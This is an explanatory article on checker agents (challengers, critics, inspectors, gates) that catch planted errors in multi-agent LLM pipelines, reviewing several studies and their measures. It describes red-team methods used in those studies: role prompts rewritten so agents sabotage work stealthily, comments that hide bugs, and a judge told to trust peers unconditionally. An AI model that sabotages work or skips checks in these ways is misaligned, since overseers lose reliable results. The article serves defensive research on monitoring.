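# Challenger, critic and inspector agents for catching planted errors in multi-agent pipelines

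## What are challenger, critic and inspector agents, and how are they tested?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and lets it act on instructions and use tools such as a code interpreter. A multi-agent pipeline is a set of these agents with different jobs that pass messages to finish a task. Challenger, critic and inspector are roles in which an agent disputes, criticises or audits what other agents in the pipeline send. Developers add these roles because one wrong message can introduce errors into all the work that later agents build on it.

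### How one wrong message spreads

In a hypothetical pipeline, a research agent reads a company's accounts and passes on the sales figures, an analyst agent calculates the growth rate, and a writer agent puts the result in a short report. The accounts show sales of $50 million last year and $55 million this year, a rise of 10%, but the research agent mistakenly passes on $65 million for this year. The analyst correctly calculates a 30% rise from the figures it received, and the writer reports that rise. The final report may not mention the $65 million.

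All three agents can run on the same model. The role prompt, a block of text at the start of each agent's input that sets out its responsibilities, makes one an analyst and another a writer. In the software used for the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a developer also chooses each agent's tools, its first task and the peers it can contact. The agents share no reasoning or chat history, so information passes between them only through messages or files in a common folder. The analyst in the example has only what the research agent wrote, unless the developer also gives it the accounts.

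Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline of this kind, with a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer answering questions about company filings. In their illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst derives an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer, which cannot see the filings, approves the analysis as sound. When they put 346 wrong figures into the researcher's output and ran the pipeline without checks, 60.7% of the errors reached the final report.

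### Why agents accept what peers send

Agents defer partly because they lack access to the source, but they also defer when they hold the evidence themselves. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions from the evidence alone, then gave them the same evidence plus a message from another agent. Of the 2,667 questions that agents got right alone, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after receiving the message, and the rate reached 32% in the worst pairing of model and task. The team audited 82 of these reversals and found that in 77 the agent had copied the other agent's specific wrong answer.

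Agents do not seem to adopt a peer's wrong answer out of deference to a colleague, since labelling the message as unverified tool output made no measurable difference. Instructing them to put the evidence first did not help either. In the reasoning the team examined, the agents typically cited the right evidence but still adopted the wrong answer. Ignoring peers does not solve the problem, because when the peer's answer was right, removing the message lowered the receiving agent's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

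Agreement among peers adds to the pressure. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers disagreed among themselves and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. These were small open models, and they varied widely (one gave up 95.5% of its correct answers, another 18.4%), so the averages are a poor guide to how strongly peers would sway a current frontier model.

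Role prompts can make matters worse. Srinivasan and colleagues, working with much stronger models, found that agents in teams tend to stick to their assigned task even when they notice a harmful result they would have fixed alone. This is partly because they follow instructions well. An analyst whose prompt mentions only growth rates has not been told to check the sales figure.

The evidence is mixed on whether an added instruction is enough. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave honest agents a false background passage. A one-sentence warning about unreliable material recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the agents decided by vote. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, however, the added instruction failed. One possible reason for the difference is that agents can set aside a doubtful passage more easily than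 a peer's worked answer.

### What each role sees and what it may do

Names vary between papers, so it helps to define the roles by what each can access and do. A gate, in the last row, is a check that a message must pass before the next agent receives it.

| Role | What it sees | What it may do | In the sales example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | The message it has just received | Object | The analyst questions the $65 million before using it |
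| Critic | A peer's work, often with the task requirements | Approve, or return the work with objections | A critic sends the growth calculation back to the analyst |
| Inspector | All traffic between agents | Rewrite a message before delivery | An extra agent changes $65 million to $55 million |
| Gate | The message at one handoff, sometimes with source data | Block or annotate the message | A program compares $65 million with the accounts |

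A checker's role does not determine whether it has the source documents. A sales figure of $65 million is plausible, so a checker without the accounts can only judge whether it looks odd or conflicts with another message. The inspector in the table can restore the $55 million figure only if that number appears somewhere in the messages or the developer has supplied the accounts.

The names Challenger and Inspector come from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The Challenger is an instruction that the researchers add to every agent's role prompt, rather than an extra agent. It warns of a "vicious agent" in the group and asks for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" on one message. The researchers reasoned that the agents usually run on the same model, so a tester already knows enough to question a coder but has not been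 told to. The Inspector is an added agent that intercepts every message. It receives the chat history and the newest response, with instructions to rewrite the response if it finds deliberate errors.

Neither prompt has a slot for source documents. Both also specify *deliberate* errors, which suits an experiment with a saboteur but fits ordinary use badly. A research agent might misread a table by accident, and a checker that took its instructions literally could pass the mistake.

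Critics are older and more varied. Huang and colleagues reproduce the critic's prompt from AgentVerse, a system that recruits "expert" agents for each problem. The critic checks the experts' solution and either marks it correct or advises how to fix it and whom to recruit. The reviewer in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, answers six questions about a piece of work, then passes or fails it. Srinivasan and colleagues did not let a coding agent finish its subtask until a reviewer approved it. They tried a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and a manager reviewing everyone.

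A gate can be ordinary code, without a language model. Singh and Pawar's gates, for example, compare each number in a message with reference values and attach a correction when the two differ by more than 2%.

### The police agent in PsySafe

Huang and colleagues credit their Inspector to the "police" agent in *PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and the Inspector's prompt still opens by describing the agent as a kind of police officer in a role play. *PsySafe* studied attacks that make agents produce dangerous content by inserting descriptions of a cruel and deceitful personality into their prompts. Its police agent was instructed only to check the safety of two agents' responses and correct them, which would not have covered a factual error such as a wrong sales figure.

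The researchers tested the police agent on a pair of agents running GPT-3.5, over three rounds of conversation, with 60 harmless tasks and 65 dangerous ones. They counted how often both agents gave dangerous responses in the same round. By the third round, the police agent had cut that rate from 45.0% to 15.0% on harmless tasks and from 21.5% to 4.6% on dangerous ones. The share of tasks with at least one dangerous response stayed at 100% for harmless tasks and 98.4% for dangerous ones.

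One would expect this pattern from a checker that steps in only after a dangerous answer. It can stop the agents from continuing, but the first dangerous answer already counts. Another defence in the same study, the "doctor" agent, rewrote the corrupted role prompts before the agents acted, and it reduced the share with any dangerous response to 21.6% and 26.2%. The police result is best treated as a historical finding, because it comes from one old model and a small set of tasks, and GPT-3.5 also judged what was dangerous.

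### Why researchers plant errors

Suppose a checker reads 1,000 ordinary messages and flags 30. Someone can review those 30, but counting the errors the checker missed would require reviewing the other 970 as well. If an experimenter plants errors, for example by changing $55 million to $65 million, they know where those errors are and can count how many of them the checker misses.

A planted error is a mistake that an experimenter or attacker deliberately puts into an agent's message or instructions. Huang and colleagues either rewrote an agent's role prompt so that it would make subtle errors while appearing to do its job, or intercepted its messages and replaced a set share of lines or sentences with wrong ones. Editing messages controls the error rate much better than prompting does. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 agents to corrupt 20% of their lines of code, the agents corrupted 1.56%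 on average. Singh and Pawar used a script that shifted dollar amounts by 15 to 40%, with fixed random seeds so that others can repeat the experiment.

The same $65 million can also be an honest mistake, where the research agent misreads a table. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *From Spark to Fire*, separating errors that arise inside the system from errors that come from outside. Becker and colleagues' experiments fall between the two, because the experimenters plant a false passage but an honest agent reads and repeats it.

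An attack is an error planted by an opponent who can adapt to the checker. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, agents spotted a bug in some code, then accepted the same faulty code once it included a comment that the bug had been corrected. A script that shifts numbers at random would not add such a comment.

A result on planted errors applies to honest mistakes or attacks only to the extent that the planted errors resemble them. In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a paper on a diabetes-screening system, the system's rule-based checks caught all 12 planted errors and flagged none of 12 clean reports. But the paper warns that these hand-made cases do not reflect the errors that occur in a clinic or how often they occur.

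### Four measures

In a hypothetical test, the sales pipeline runs 200 times with a checker between the research agent and the analyst. In 100 runs, the experimenter plants the wrong figure of $65 million in the message; in the other 100, the message carries the correct $55 million. The checker flags 70 of the wrong messages and 5 of the correct ones, and 40 final reports still contain the planted error. When the experimenter scores each whole report as right or wrong, the pipeline gets 90 out of 100 right with no planted errors and no checker, 20 with planted errors and no checker, and 55 with planted errors and the checker.

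- Detection rate, the share of wrong messages that the checker flags: 70 ÷ 100 = 70%.
- False alarm rate, the share of correct messages that the checker flags as wrong: 5 ÷ 100 = 5%.
- Survival rate, the share of planted errors still present in the final output: 40 ÷ 100 = 40%.
- Share of loss recovered, the part of the lost performance that the defence wins back: (55 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20) = 50%.

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate from clean runs, because a checker that flags every message detects 100% of errors. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) therefore pairs 637 faulty runs with clean runs from the same episodes and subtracts the false alarm rate from the detection rate. The sales checker would score 65 points on this measure, while a checker that flags everything or approves everything would score zero. In practice, the harm from a given false alarm rate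 also depends on how rare real errors are.

Published "false positive rates" use different denominators. Singh and Pawar report 0.4%, which is one mistaken intervention out of 266 interventions, rather than out of all the correct figures that passed through the gates. It therefore can't be compared with the 5% above.

The survival rate in the example exceeds the 30% of errors the checker missed because 10 flagged errors went uncorrected. Real systems also leave detected errors uncorrected. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that operate a computer through typed commands detected an average of 61% of their own wrong solutions and repaired only about half of those they detected. Singh and Pawar's gates suppressed some wrong figures without restoring the right ones. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent left a gap where the number should have been.

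Measuring survival also requires a rule for when an error is "still present". Searching for the number is not enough, because a report can rely on the $65 million without printing it ("sales grew by nearly a third") or print it only to reject it ("the research agent gave $65 million, but the accounts show $55 million"). Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted an error if its output states the error or relies on it, and they exclude explicit rejections. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automated judge that lacked such a rule. In a travel-planning pipeline with planted errors about the destination and the weather, the judge penalised agents for reporting their teammates' mistakes, which is what a checking role should do.

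Huang and colleagues' two roles together recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to planted errors. This share is meaningful only when the errors lower the score. In some of their tests, mostly with systems built on debate or repeated exchange, planting errors raised the score, because an obvious mistake prompted the agents to recheck the work and fix existing faults too. In those cases, only the raw scores are worth comparing.

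## How much of the damage do these roles undo?

Working together, the Challenger and Inspector recovered 96.4% of the lost performance in the best of four tests and 54.5% in the worst. Other researchers have tested checks with different powers on different tasks, with results ranging from complete repair of malformed tool calls to a verifier that never raised accuracy.

### What planted errors cost without a defence

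Huang and colleagues planted errors in six existing multi-agent systems, which they sorted by how the agents communicate.

| Structure | How messages travel | Systems | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One way, down a chain | MetaGPT (five agents imitating a software company); Self-collaboration (an analyst, a coder and a tester) | 23.7 points |
| Flat | Back and forth between equals | Camel (a "user" that instructs an "assistant"); SPP (one model playing two to five personas) | 10.5 points |
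| Hierarchical | Partly back and forth, under a higher-level agent | MAD (two debaters and a judge); AgentVerse (recruited experts and a critic) | 5.5 points |

The tasks were 164 Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 Chinese sentences to translate into English, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. Scores run from 0 to 100. Each drop in the table is an average over the tasks, two models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) and two ways of planting errors.

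AutoTransform rewrites an agent's role prompt, after first having a language model list ways the job could go subtly wrong. AutoInject alters the agent's messages and by default corrupts a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message. Under both methods, the faulty agent is one that does the actual work, such as the coder, and the other agents do not know it is faulty.

The damage varied widely by model and task. Rewriting a prompt in the linear systems lowered the score by 17.4 points on GPT-3.5 and by 37.1 points on GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of the instruction to make errors, while GPT-4o agents followed it well. Scores fell by an average of 22.6 points on code and 9.9 on arithmetic, but only about 5 each on translation and text comparison.

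Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' small losses to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer and can discard a bad one. Hierarchical systems also lost least when the researchers switched to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Rewriting a prompt lowered their performance by 9.2 points, compared with 37.8 for flat systems and 61.9 for linear ones. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of structure. The researchers acknowledge that every system kept its own prompts. Self-collaboration and SPP also only write code, so on the other three tasks MetaGPT is the only linear system and Camel the only flat one.

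Multi-agent systems already repair part of the damage without a Challenger or Inspector. When a single GPT-3.5 agent's prompt was rewritten, the share of Python problems it solved fell from 58.4% to 3.9%. The average for multi-agent systems fell only from 64.7% to 44.9%, which the researchers attribute to the honest agents that review and test the work. A Challenger or Inspector adds to this existing checking.

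### What the Challenger and the Inspector won back

Huang and colleagues tested the defences on Self-collaboration and Camel, one system from each of the two more fragile structures, and only on the Python problems.

The Challenger's prompt requires each agent to give a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" before starting its own work, but includes no instructions for what to do after an "unsafe" verdict. A Challenger's objection therefore changes nothing until some agent acts on it, whereas an Inspector can repair a message on its own.

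The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the share of loss recovered in brackets.

| System and planting method | No errors | Errors, no defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, rewritten prompt | 76.2 | 43.3 | 70.7 (83.3%) | 74.4 (94.5%) | 75.0 (96.4%) |
| Self-collaboration, altered messages | 76.2 | 40.9 | 72.0 (88.1%) | 67.7 (75.9%) | 73.8 (93.2%) |
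| Camel, rewritten prompt | 62.2 | 32.5 | 43.5 (37.0%) | 41.8 (31.3%) | 48.7 (54.5%) |
| Camel, altered messages | 62.2 | 29.3 | 40.2 (33.1%) | 44.2 (45.3%) | 48.6 (58.7%) |

The headline figure comes from the top row, where the rewritten prompt lowered Self-collaboration's score by 76.2 − 43.3 = 32.9 points. Using the two roles together raised it by 75.0 − 43.3 = 31.7 points, which is 96.4% of the loss. Of the 164 problems, about 54 were lost to the planted errors, and the defences recovered about 52 of them.

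In their abstract, Huang and colleagues describe this as recovering 96.4% of the *errors*, but the experiment measured how many problems the system solved at the end, so it gives no detection rate for either role. In their conference slides, they describe the result more modestly as recovering "partial performance", which fits Camel much better than the 96.4% does.

The Inspector scored higher than the Challenger against the rewritten prompt in Self-collaboration and against altered messages in Camel, and the Challenger scored higher in the other two rows. These mixed results and small gaps don't establish which role is better. In Self-collaboration with altered messages, for example, the Challenger led by 4.3 points, or seven of 164 problems, but a score near 70% on that many problems has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Using both roles gave the highest score in all four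 rows, though in the top row it beat the Inspector alone by only one problem.

The choice of system mattered far more than the choice of role. Both roles together recovered more than 93% of the loss in Self-collaboration and less than 59% in Camel. Huang and colleagues do not explain this gap. One plausible reason is that Self-collaboration runs its code through an external compiler, so its agents don't have to rely only on their own reading of the code. Another is that Camel has only one honest agent left once its assistant is faulty, while Self-collaboration has two.

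In runs without planted errors, adding both roles raised Self-collaboration's score from 76.2 to 76.8 and Camel's from 62.2 to 63.8. The extra model calls did little to improve the code in general, so the much larger gains in the faulty runs probably do come from undoing the planted errors. Adding a single role to clean runs lowered the score by at most 1.6 points, for the Challenger in Self-collaboration, even though the Challenger's prompt contained a false warning about a saboteur.

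### How far the 96.4% carries

Huang and colleagues do not name a model alongside their defence results, but the scores without a defence match those they report elsewhere for GPT-3.5, including 76.2 and 62.2 for the clean runs. The defence results are therefore for GPT-3.5, which was already old when the paper appeared in 2025. They do not show how well the roles would work against the stealthier errors that GPT-4o agents produced.

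HumanEval also suits a checker unusually well. Each problem specifies what a short function must do, so an agent that distrusts the code it receives can work out the correct version from the task. But the analyst in the previous section's sales example can't tell from a request for a growth rate that last year's figure was right and this year's was wrong.

Because the problems are so self-contained, a developer could also discard the team's work and start again. A single GPT-3.5 agent with no planted errors solved 58.4% of them. Camel with a faulty assistant and both defences solved at most 48.7%, so anyone who suspected the assistant would have done better to switch to one clean agent. In Self-collaboration, the defended team solved at least 73.8%, so keeping the team and adding the defences was better than starting again with a single agent.

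The tests of these defences did not cover arithmetic, translation or text comparison tasks, or any hierarchical system. Each test had only one planted faulty agent.

### When planted errors improved the work

The cases where planting errors raised the score come from the tests without defences. With altered messages, scores rose in MAD, Camel and AgentVerse, mostly on translation and text comparison. The largest rise was 12.1%, for MAD running GPT-3.5 on text comparison. That test has only 80 items, so the rise is at most ten answers.

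One Camel conversation shows how this can happen. A function for the Fibonacci sequence already returned 0 where it should have returned 1, and the researchers planted another mistake just below it. The second agent asked for a correction to the planted mistake without mentioning the old one. The first agent then rewrote the function and fixed both. Huang and colleagues call this double checking. They also suggest that in debates, agents that share a model can get stuck repeating themselves until an outrageous error changes the direction of the discussion.

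Rewritten prompts had this effect only once, in MAD on GPT-4o. The effect is probably rare because an agent told to be stealthy makes errors that do not trigger a recheck.

Double checking also makes the defence results harder to interpret. After an objection, an agent redoes the work and may fix faults that the objection didn't mention. A higher final score after adding a Challenger is therefore evidence that the work improved, but not proof that the Challenger found the planted error.

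### A verifier that did not help, and a sentence that did

Becker and colleagues tested checking in debates where every agent was honest. Three agents discussed a question after one, two or all three of them had read a false passage pointing to a wrong answer. The debates used only questions whose passages two judge models had both rated as misleading. This left 183 fill-in-the-blank sentences that test common sense, 114 judgements about whether an action is ethical, and 98 factual questions that take several steps to answer. The agents ran on three open models (Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B). They voted after three rounds and, if tied, debated for up to two more.

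Debate by itself was a weak check. The baseline was a silent vote, in which three copies of the model answered separately and the same number of them had the false passage. When only one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote, and on the ethical questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. A lone misinformed agent could persuade its peers in a debate, but in a silent vote they outnumbered it. Debate did better only when two or all three agents were misinformed. Its advantage was as large as 24 points, but did not appear for every model and task.

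The researchers then added a verifier to the debates with one misinformed agent. The verifier read the whole discussion once, listed every factual claim that the task did not support, and marked each as plausible or doubtful. The researchers instructed it not to solve the task or state an answer. The agents saw this list before they finalised their answers and voted.

The verifier changed between 2% and 25% of the groups' final answers, depending on the model and task. It did not raise accuracy in any of the nine combinations of model and task. On the ethical questions, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama 3.3 and 8 points for GLM-4.7.

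The one-sentence warning about unreliable material did better and required no extra model call. It also told the agents to check any extra information against their own knowledge and the task. The largest gain under voting, 18 points, came from debates in which all three agents had read the false passage. In these debates, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations. When the last speaker's answer stood instead of the vote, the largest gain was 28 points. The false passages had lowered accuracy in these debates by 14 to 47 points, so even the best gain under voting would have recovered less than half of the largest loss.

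With one misinformed agent, the sentence helped on the common-sense questions, and on the ethical questions for GPT-OSS. In those cases it recovered 6 to 10 points, compared with losses of roughly 10 to 16. Elsewhere, the two honest agents usually outvoted the misinformed one anyway.

Becker and colleagues also tried the warning sentence with a true passage and with no passage. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that developers can use the warning without knowing whether the material is reliable. That seems a reasonable default, although tests with 100 to 150 questions could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

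### Why the Inspector repaired work and the verifier did not

The clearest difference is that an Inspector can correct errors. Its rewrite replaces the faulty message before any other agent reads it. The verifier could only comment, and did so after the agents had stated their solutions.

The agents that read the verifier's comments also had little room to use them. The prompt for the final answer instructed each agent to take the verifier's report into account, but then to extract the solution from its own previous response without modifying the text. In the vote that followed, agents could choose only among the answers already listed. If all three agents had arrived at the same wrong answer, even a perfect report would have had almost no way to change it.

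Becker and colleagues similarly conclude that a remedy has to be part of the discussion itself. The scepticism sentence and the Challenger both meet this condition because they are instructions that reach every agent before it commits to an answer. Both recovered part of the loss.

The checkers also had different evidence. An agent reading a Python function can trace what the code does and compare that with the problem statement. By contrast, one of the factual questions in Becker and colleagues' dataset asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. Nothing in the question supports the correct answer, Cambodia, and the false passage points to 856, the code for Laos. A verifier told to list claims that the task does not support would have to list "855 is Cambodia" alongside the false claims. It could tell them apart only from what the model remembered, which the debaters also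 relied on.

There was also less damage to undo in the debates. A faulty coder lowered Self-collaboration's score by at least 33 points, so a moderately good correction would show up clearly. One misinformed debater lowered the score by only 3 to 16 points, because two honest peers could outvote it. Becker and colleagues did not test the verifier with two or three misinformed agents, where there was more damage to undo. The smaller damage cannot be the whole explanation, however, since the scepticism sentence produced gains in some debates where the verifier produced none.

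The two studies differ in models, tasks, evidence, timing and powers, so neither shows which difference matters most. Timing and the power to correct have the best support. The verifier and the sentence were tested on the same questions, models and false passages, and only the one that acted early helped.

### Recovery from fifteen kinds of fault

The problem persists with newer models. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in three systems running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They changed prompts, rewrote agents' outputs, and duplicated or misdirected messages. The systems were MetaGPT, which wrote code for the HumanEval problems; Camel, which shopped on a simulated website; and Table-Critic, which answered questions about tables.

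The study tested how well each system's existing design handled errors, without adding a Challenger or Inspector. Table-Critic has the strongest built-in check, because a judge agent evaluates every answer and starts a round of criticism and revision when it finds a mistake. MetaGPT, by contrast, mostly passes work from one agent to the next.

Their robustness score takes the tasks a system solves without faults and measures the share it still solves with a fault planted. A score of 100% means the fault did no damage. Unlike the share of loss recovered, the score does not compare defended and undefended versions of the same system.

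| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot be carried out | 43.8% (DeepSeek-V3), 55.9% (GPT-5) | Above 89% with both models |
| Conflicting roles merged in one agent's prompt | 24–32% | 91.1% (DeepSeek-V3), 79.3% (GPT-5) |
| A contradictory or vague request from the user | At most 13.7% | 16.7–40.5% |
| An instruction to trust a peer without checking | 0% | 70.6% (DeepSeek-V3), 6.3% (GPT-5) |

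The top row seems to be the basis for the abstract's claim that closed-loop designs neutralise "over 40% of faults" that cause linear ones to fail. The row shows a gap of about 45 points between two systems that do different jobs. A bad plan may do less harm when the task is looking something up in a table than when it is writing a program. The gap is consistent with a benefit from critique loops, but measuring that benefit would require testing one system with and without its judge.

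Both systems failed most of the time when the request was contradictory or vague. A checker would normally compare the work against the request, but in these cases the request itself contained the mistake. Some agents noticed a contradiction but had no way to ask the user about it.

The stronger model helped when it had something to check against. When Jia and colleagues planted false facts in MetaGPT, the robustness score was 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3 and 45.3% with GPT-5. MetaGPT keeps earlier messages in a shared pool, and GPT-5 made better use of it by comparing what it received with the original task. But GPT-5 had solved 99% of the problems without faults, and it lost more than half of those when the facts were false. Huang and colleagues altered messages in MetaGPT running on GPT-3.5, and its score on the same benchmark fell from 50.0% to 26.8%, a loss of nearly half. The planted errors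 differed, so the two losses are only roughly comparable, but they give little reason to assume that a chain of agents running on a newer model corrects itself.

Faults that break a visible rule were much easier to undo. When a tool call had the wrong format or parameters, or went to the wrong tool, the systems reacted in at least 85% of cases and fixed the immediate fault whenever they did. Final task success was still as low as about 61% in some settings, because a repaired step can leave other damage. In MetaGPT, ordinary code that filters duplicated and looping messages caught every such fault, and more than 93% of the tasks succeeded.

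Jia and colleagues also report that agents' reasoning responded to false facts in 100% of cases. This is not a detection rate, because their list of responses includes fully accepting a false fact and acting on it. The low robustness scores in MetaGPT show that many agents failed to correct the error.

The bottom row of the table comes from an attack on Table-Critic's judge. The researchers told the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and challenged the suspicious reasoning. GPT-5 followed it, and in more than nine out of ten of its failures the judge accepted the wrong reasoning without starting the round of criticism and revision.

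## What decides whether a checker finds a planted error?

A checker's chance of finding a planted error depends on the kind of error, the evidence the checker can consult, and its place in the pipeline. In one test on clinical records, for example, a rule-based checker found every action on the wrong patient but none of the actions with a wrong clinical code.

### Errors of form and errors of meaning

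In their code-writing tests, Huang and colleagues compared syntactic errors with semantic ones. A syntactic error breaks the rules of the programming language, as a missing bracket does. A semantic error leaves code that runs but does the wrong thing, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0. (Their formal definition of a syntactic error is looser and takes in mistakes of logic and fact, but their discussion follows the ordinary usage.)

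Semantic errors did more damage than syntactic errors on average across the six systems. Syntactic errors had little effect on Self-collaboration, where a compiler rejects broken code, or on MAD, where a judge agent gives the final answer. MAD even scored higher with syntactic errors than without them. Huang and colleagues suggest that broken syntax is easy for a model to detect because it was trained on a lot of working code. A semantic error looks like ordinary code, so an agent can find it only by working out what the task requires.

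Errors can also be easier to find when there are more of them. When the researchers raised the share of corrupted lines in a message from 40% to 60%, the scores of MetaGPT, Self-collaboration and MAD rose because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Corrupting more of the faulty agent's messages lowered scores more than adding errors to each message did.

A reassuring comment can hide an error that agents would otherwise find. For example, agents accepted the bug once it had a comment describing it as corrected. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems, and conclude that the models give natural language more weight than the code it describes. They present this as a case study and don't report how often it happens.

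The detection rate also depends on which errors the experimenters choose to plant. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an early example from OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They gave the contractors access to a model critic and asked them to confirm that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques, caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

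McAleese and colleagues also had a set of natural bugs, which reviewers had found in ChatGPT's ordinary output. These were less severe on average and easier for people to spot, partly because a person had already caught each one. Neither set represents model mistakes that nobody notices. To look for those, the researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without a critique marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount.

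### Faulty reasoning in scientific papers

Errors of meaning are much harder to find in a long document than in a short function. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) built a set of conference papers with deliberate flaws in their logic. Each flaw conflicts with something else in the same paper, so a reader can find it without an outside source.

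*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 of these papers to test an agent that writes peer reviews. Each paper had three altered versions: one with a result changed to contradict the conclusion, one with a finding exaggerated beyond its evidence, and one with a conclusion changed so that it no longer followed from the results. The agent reads a paper section by section, keeps a log of claims and open questions, and builds its review from the log. A planted error counted as detected if the review named it as a weakness.

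ProReviewer detected 27% of the errors using a model with 8 billion parameters. AI-Scientist-v2, the best of the other systems, detected 21% using a model with 397 billion parameters. The gap was widest for exaggerated findings, at 24% against 9%. Another model judged whether each review had named the error. A comparison with human judgements suggests that about one in eight of the detections it counted was wrong, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

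The researchers then examined 150 of ProReviewer's misses, 50 for each type of error, and found different causes:

- With altered results, the agent often failed to look. In about half of the misses, it did not compare the altered value with the relevant table or figure. It might, for example, record the text's claim of an improvement as supported when the altered number in the table showed none.
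- With altered conclusions, the agent had often found the error. In 44% of the misses, its log noted the inconsistency, but the final review listed other weaknesses instead.
- With exaggerated findings, the hardest cases swapped cause and effect. "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound plausible, so the agent would have had to work out from the design of the experiment which one the evidence supported.

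These problems need different remedies. A stronger model might reason better about causes, but an agent that never opens the table needs a procedure that requires it to. An agent that drops a valid objection from its final list needs a better way of choosing what to report.

### Rules and model judges on clinical records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, compared two very different kinds of checker on the same errors. The agents worked in a simulated electronic health record system, where they looked up laboratory results and ordered drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies of them, each with one planted error.

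One checker was a program with fixed rules and access to the full record. The other was a panel of six open models that each read the run and judged whether it contained an error. The table gives the detection rates for the program and for a majority of the panel.

| Planted error | Runs | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
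| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order placed or left out against the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

An alarm from either checker would have caught 97% of the errors. For seven of the eight types, at least one of the two found every case, so the dozen or so errors that both missed must all have been misreported values.

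The rule checker missed every wrong code because none of its rules compared the code with the task. Its rules covered the patient's identity, laboratory checks, doses, reported values, and whether the agent had submitted the orders it claimed to. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in checks, describes this as a general limit of gates written in code, which give the same verdict every time but pass any error their rules don't cover. The judges were not restricted to fixed rules and recognised wrong codes and units well. They did worse at comparing a reported value with the record, which a program can do mechanically.

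The rule checker's 71% detection rate comes without an independent false alarm rate. Ghafouri selected the correct runs partly because they passed the rule checker, so it could not have flagged any of them. The individual judges flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct runs. Ghafouri also wrote the rules and chose the errors. In a hospital, there would probably be more kinds of error that the rules do not cover.

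### What the judges could see

Ghafouri also varied how much of each run the judges saw. The table gives the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points, averaged over the six judges. In all four rows, the judges received the same instruction, to examine each step for errors.

| What the judges saw | Errors that left the final answer unchanged | Errors that changed the final answer | False alarms |
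|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the agent's commands | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Also the replies from the record system | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

The −1 in the top row follows from the design. If an agent skips a laboratory check but gives the same final answer, a judge that sees only the answer reads the same text in the faulty run and the correct one, so even a very capable judge can do no better than chance. The benchmark's own grader also accepted all 38 runs with a skipped check. When the judges saw only the answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs.

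Seeing the commands helped the judges notice missing steps and wrong orders, but didn't show them whether a reported value was true. The record system's replies supplied the true values and raised the score for misreported values by 64 points. That score fell by 18 points when the judges also saw the agent's reasoning, possibly because the reasoning sometimes repeated the wrong value as if it were established. In some cases, judges noted the contradiction and approved the run anyway.

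The evidence a judge saw mattered more than its instructions or medical training. When judges saw the same parts of the run, changing the instructions moved the score by at most 10 points. Medical training did not help. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, scored 73 when shown the full run, while the general model of the same size scored 81. MedGemma also missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, which no other judge did.

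### Evidence that disappears between agents

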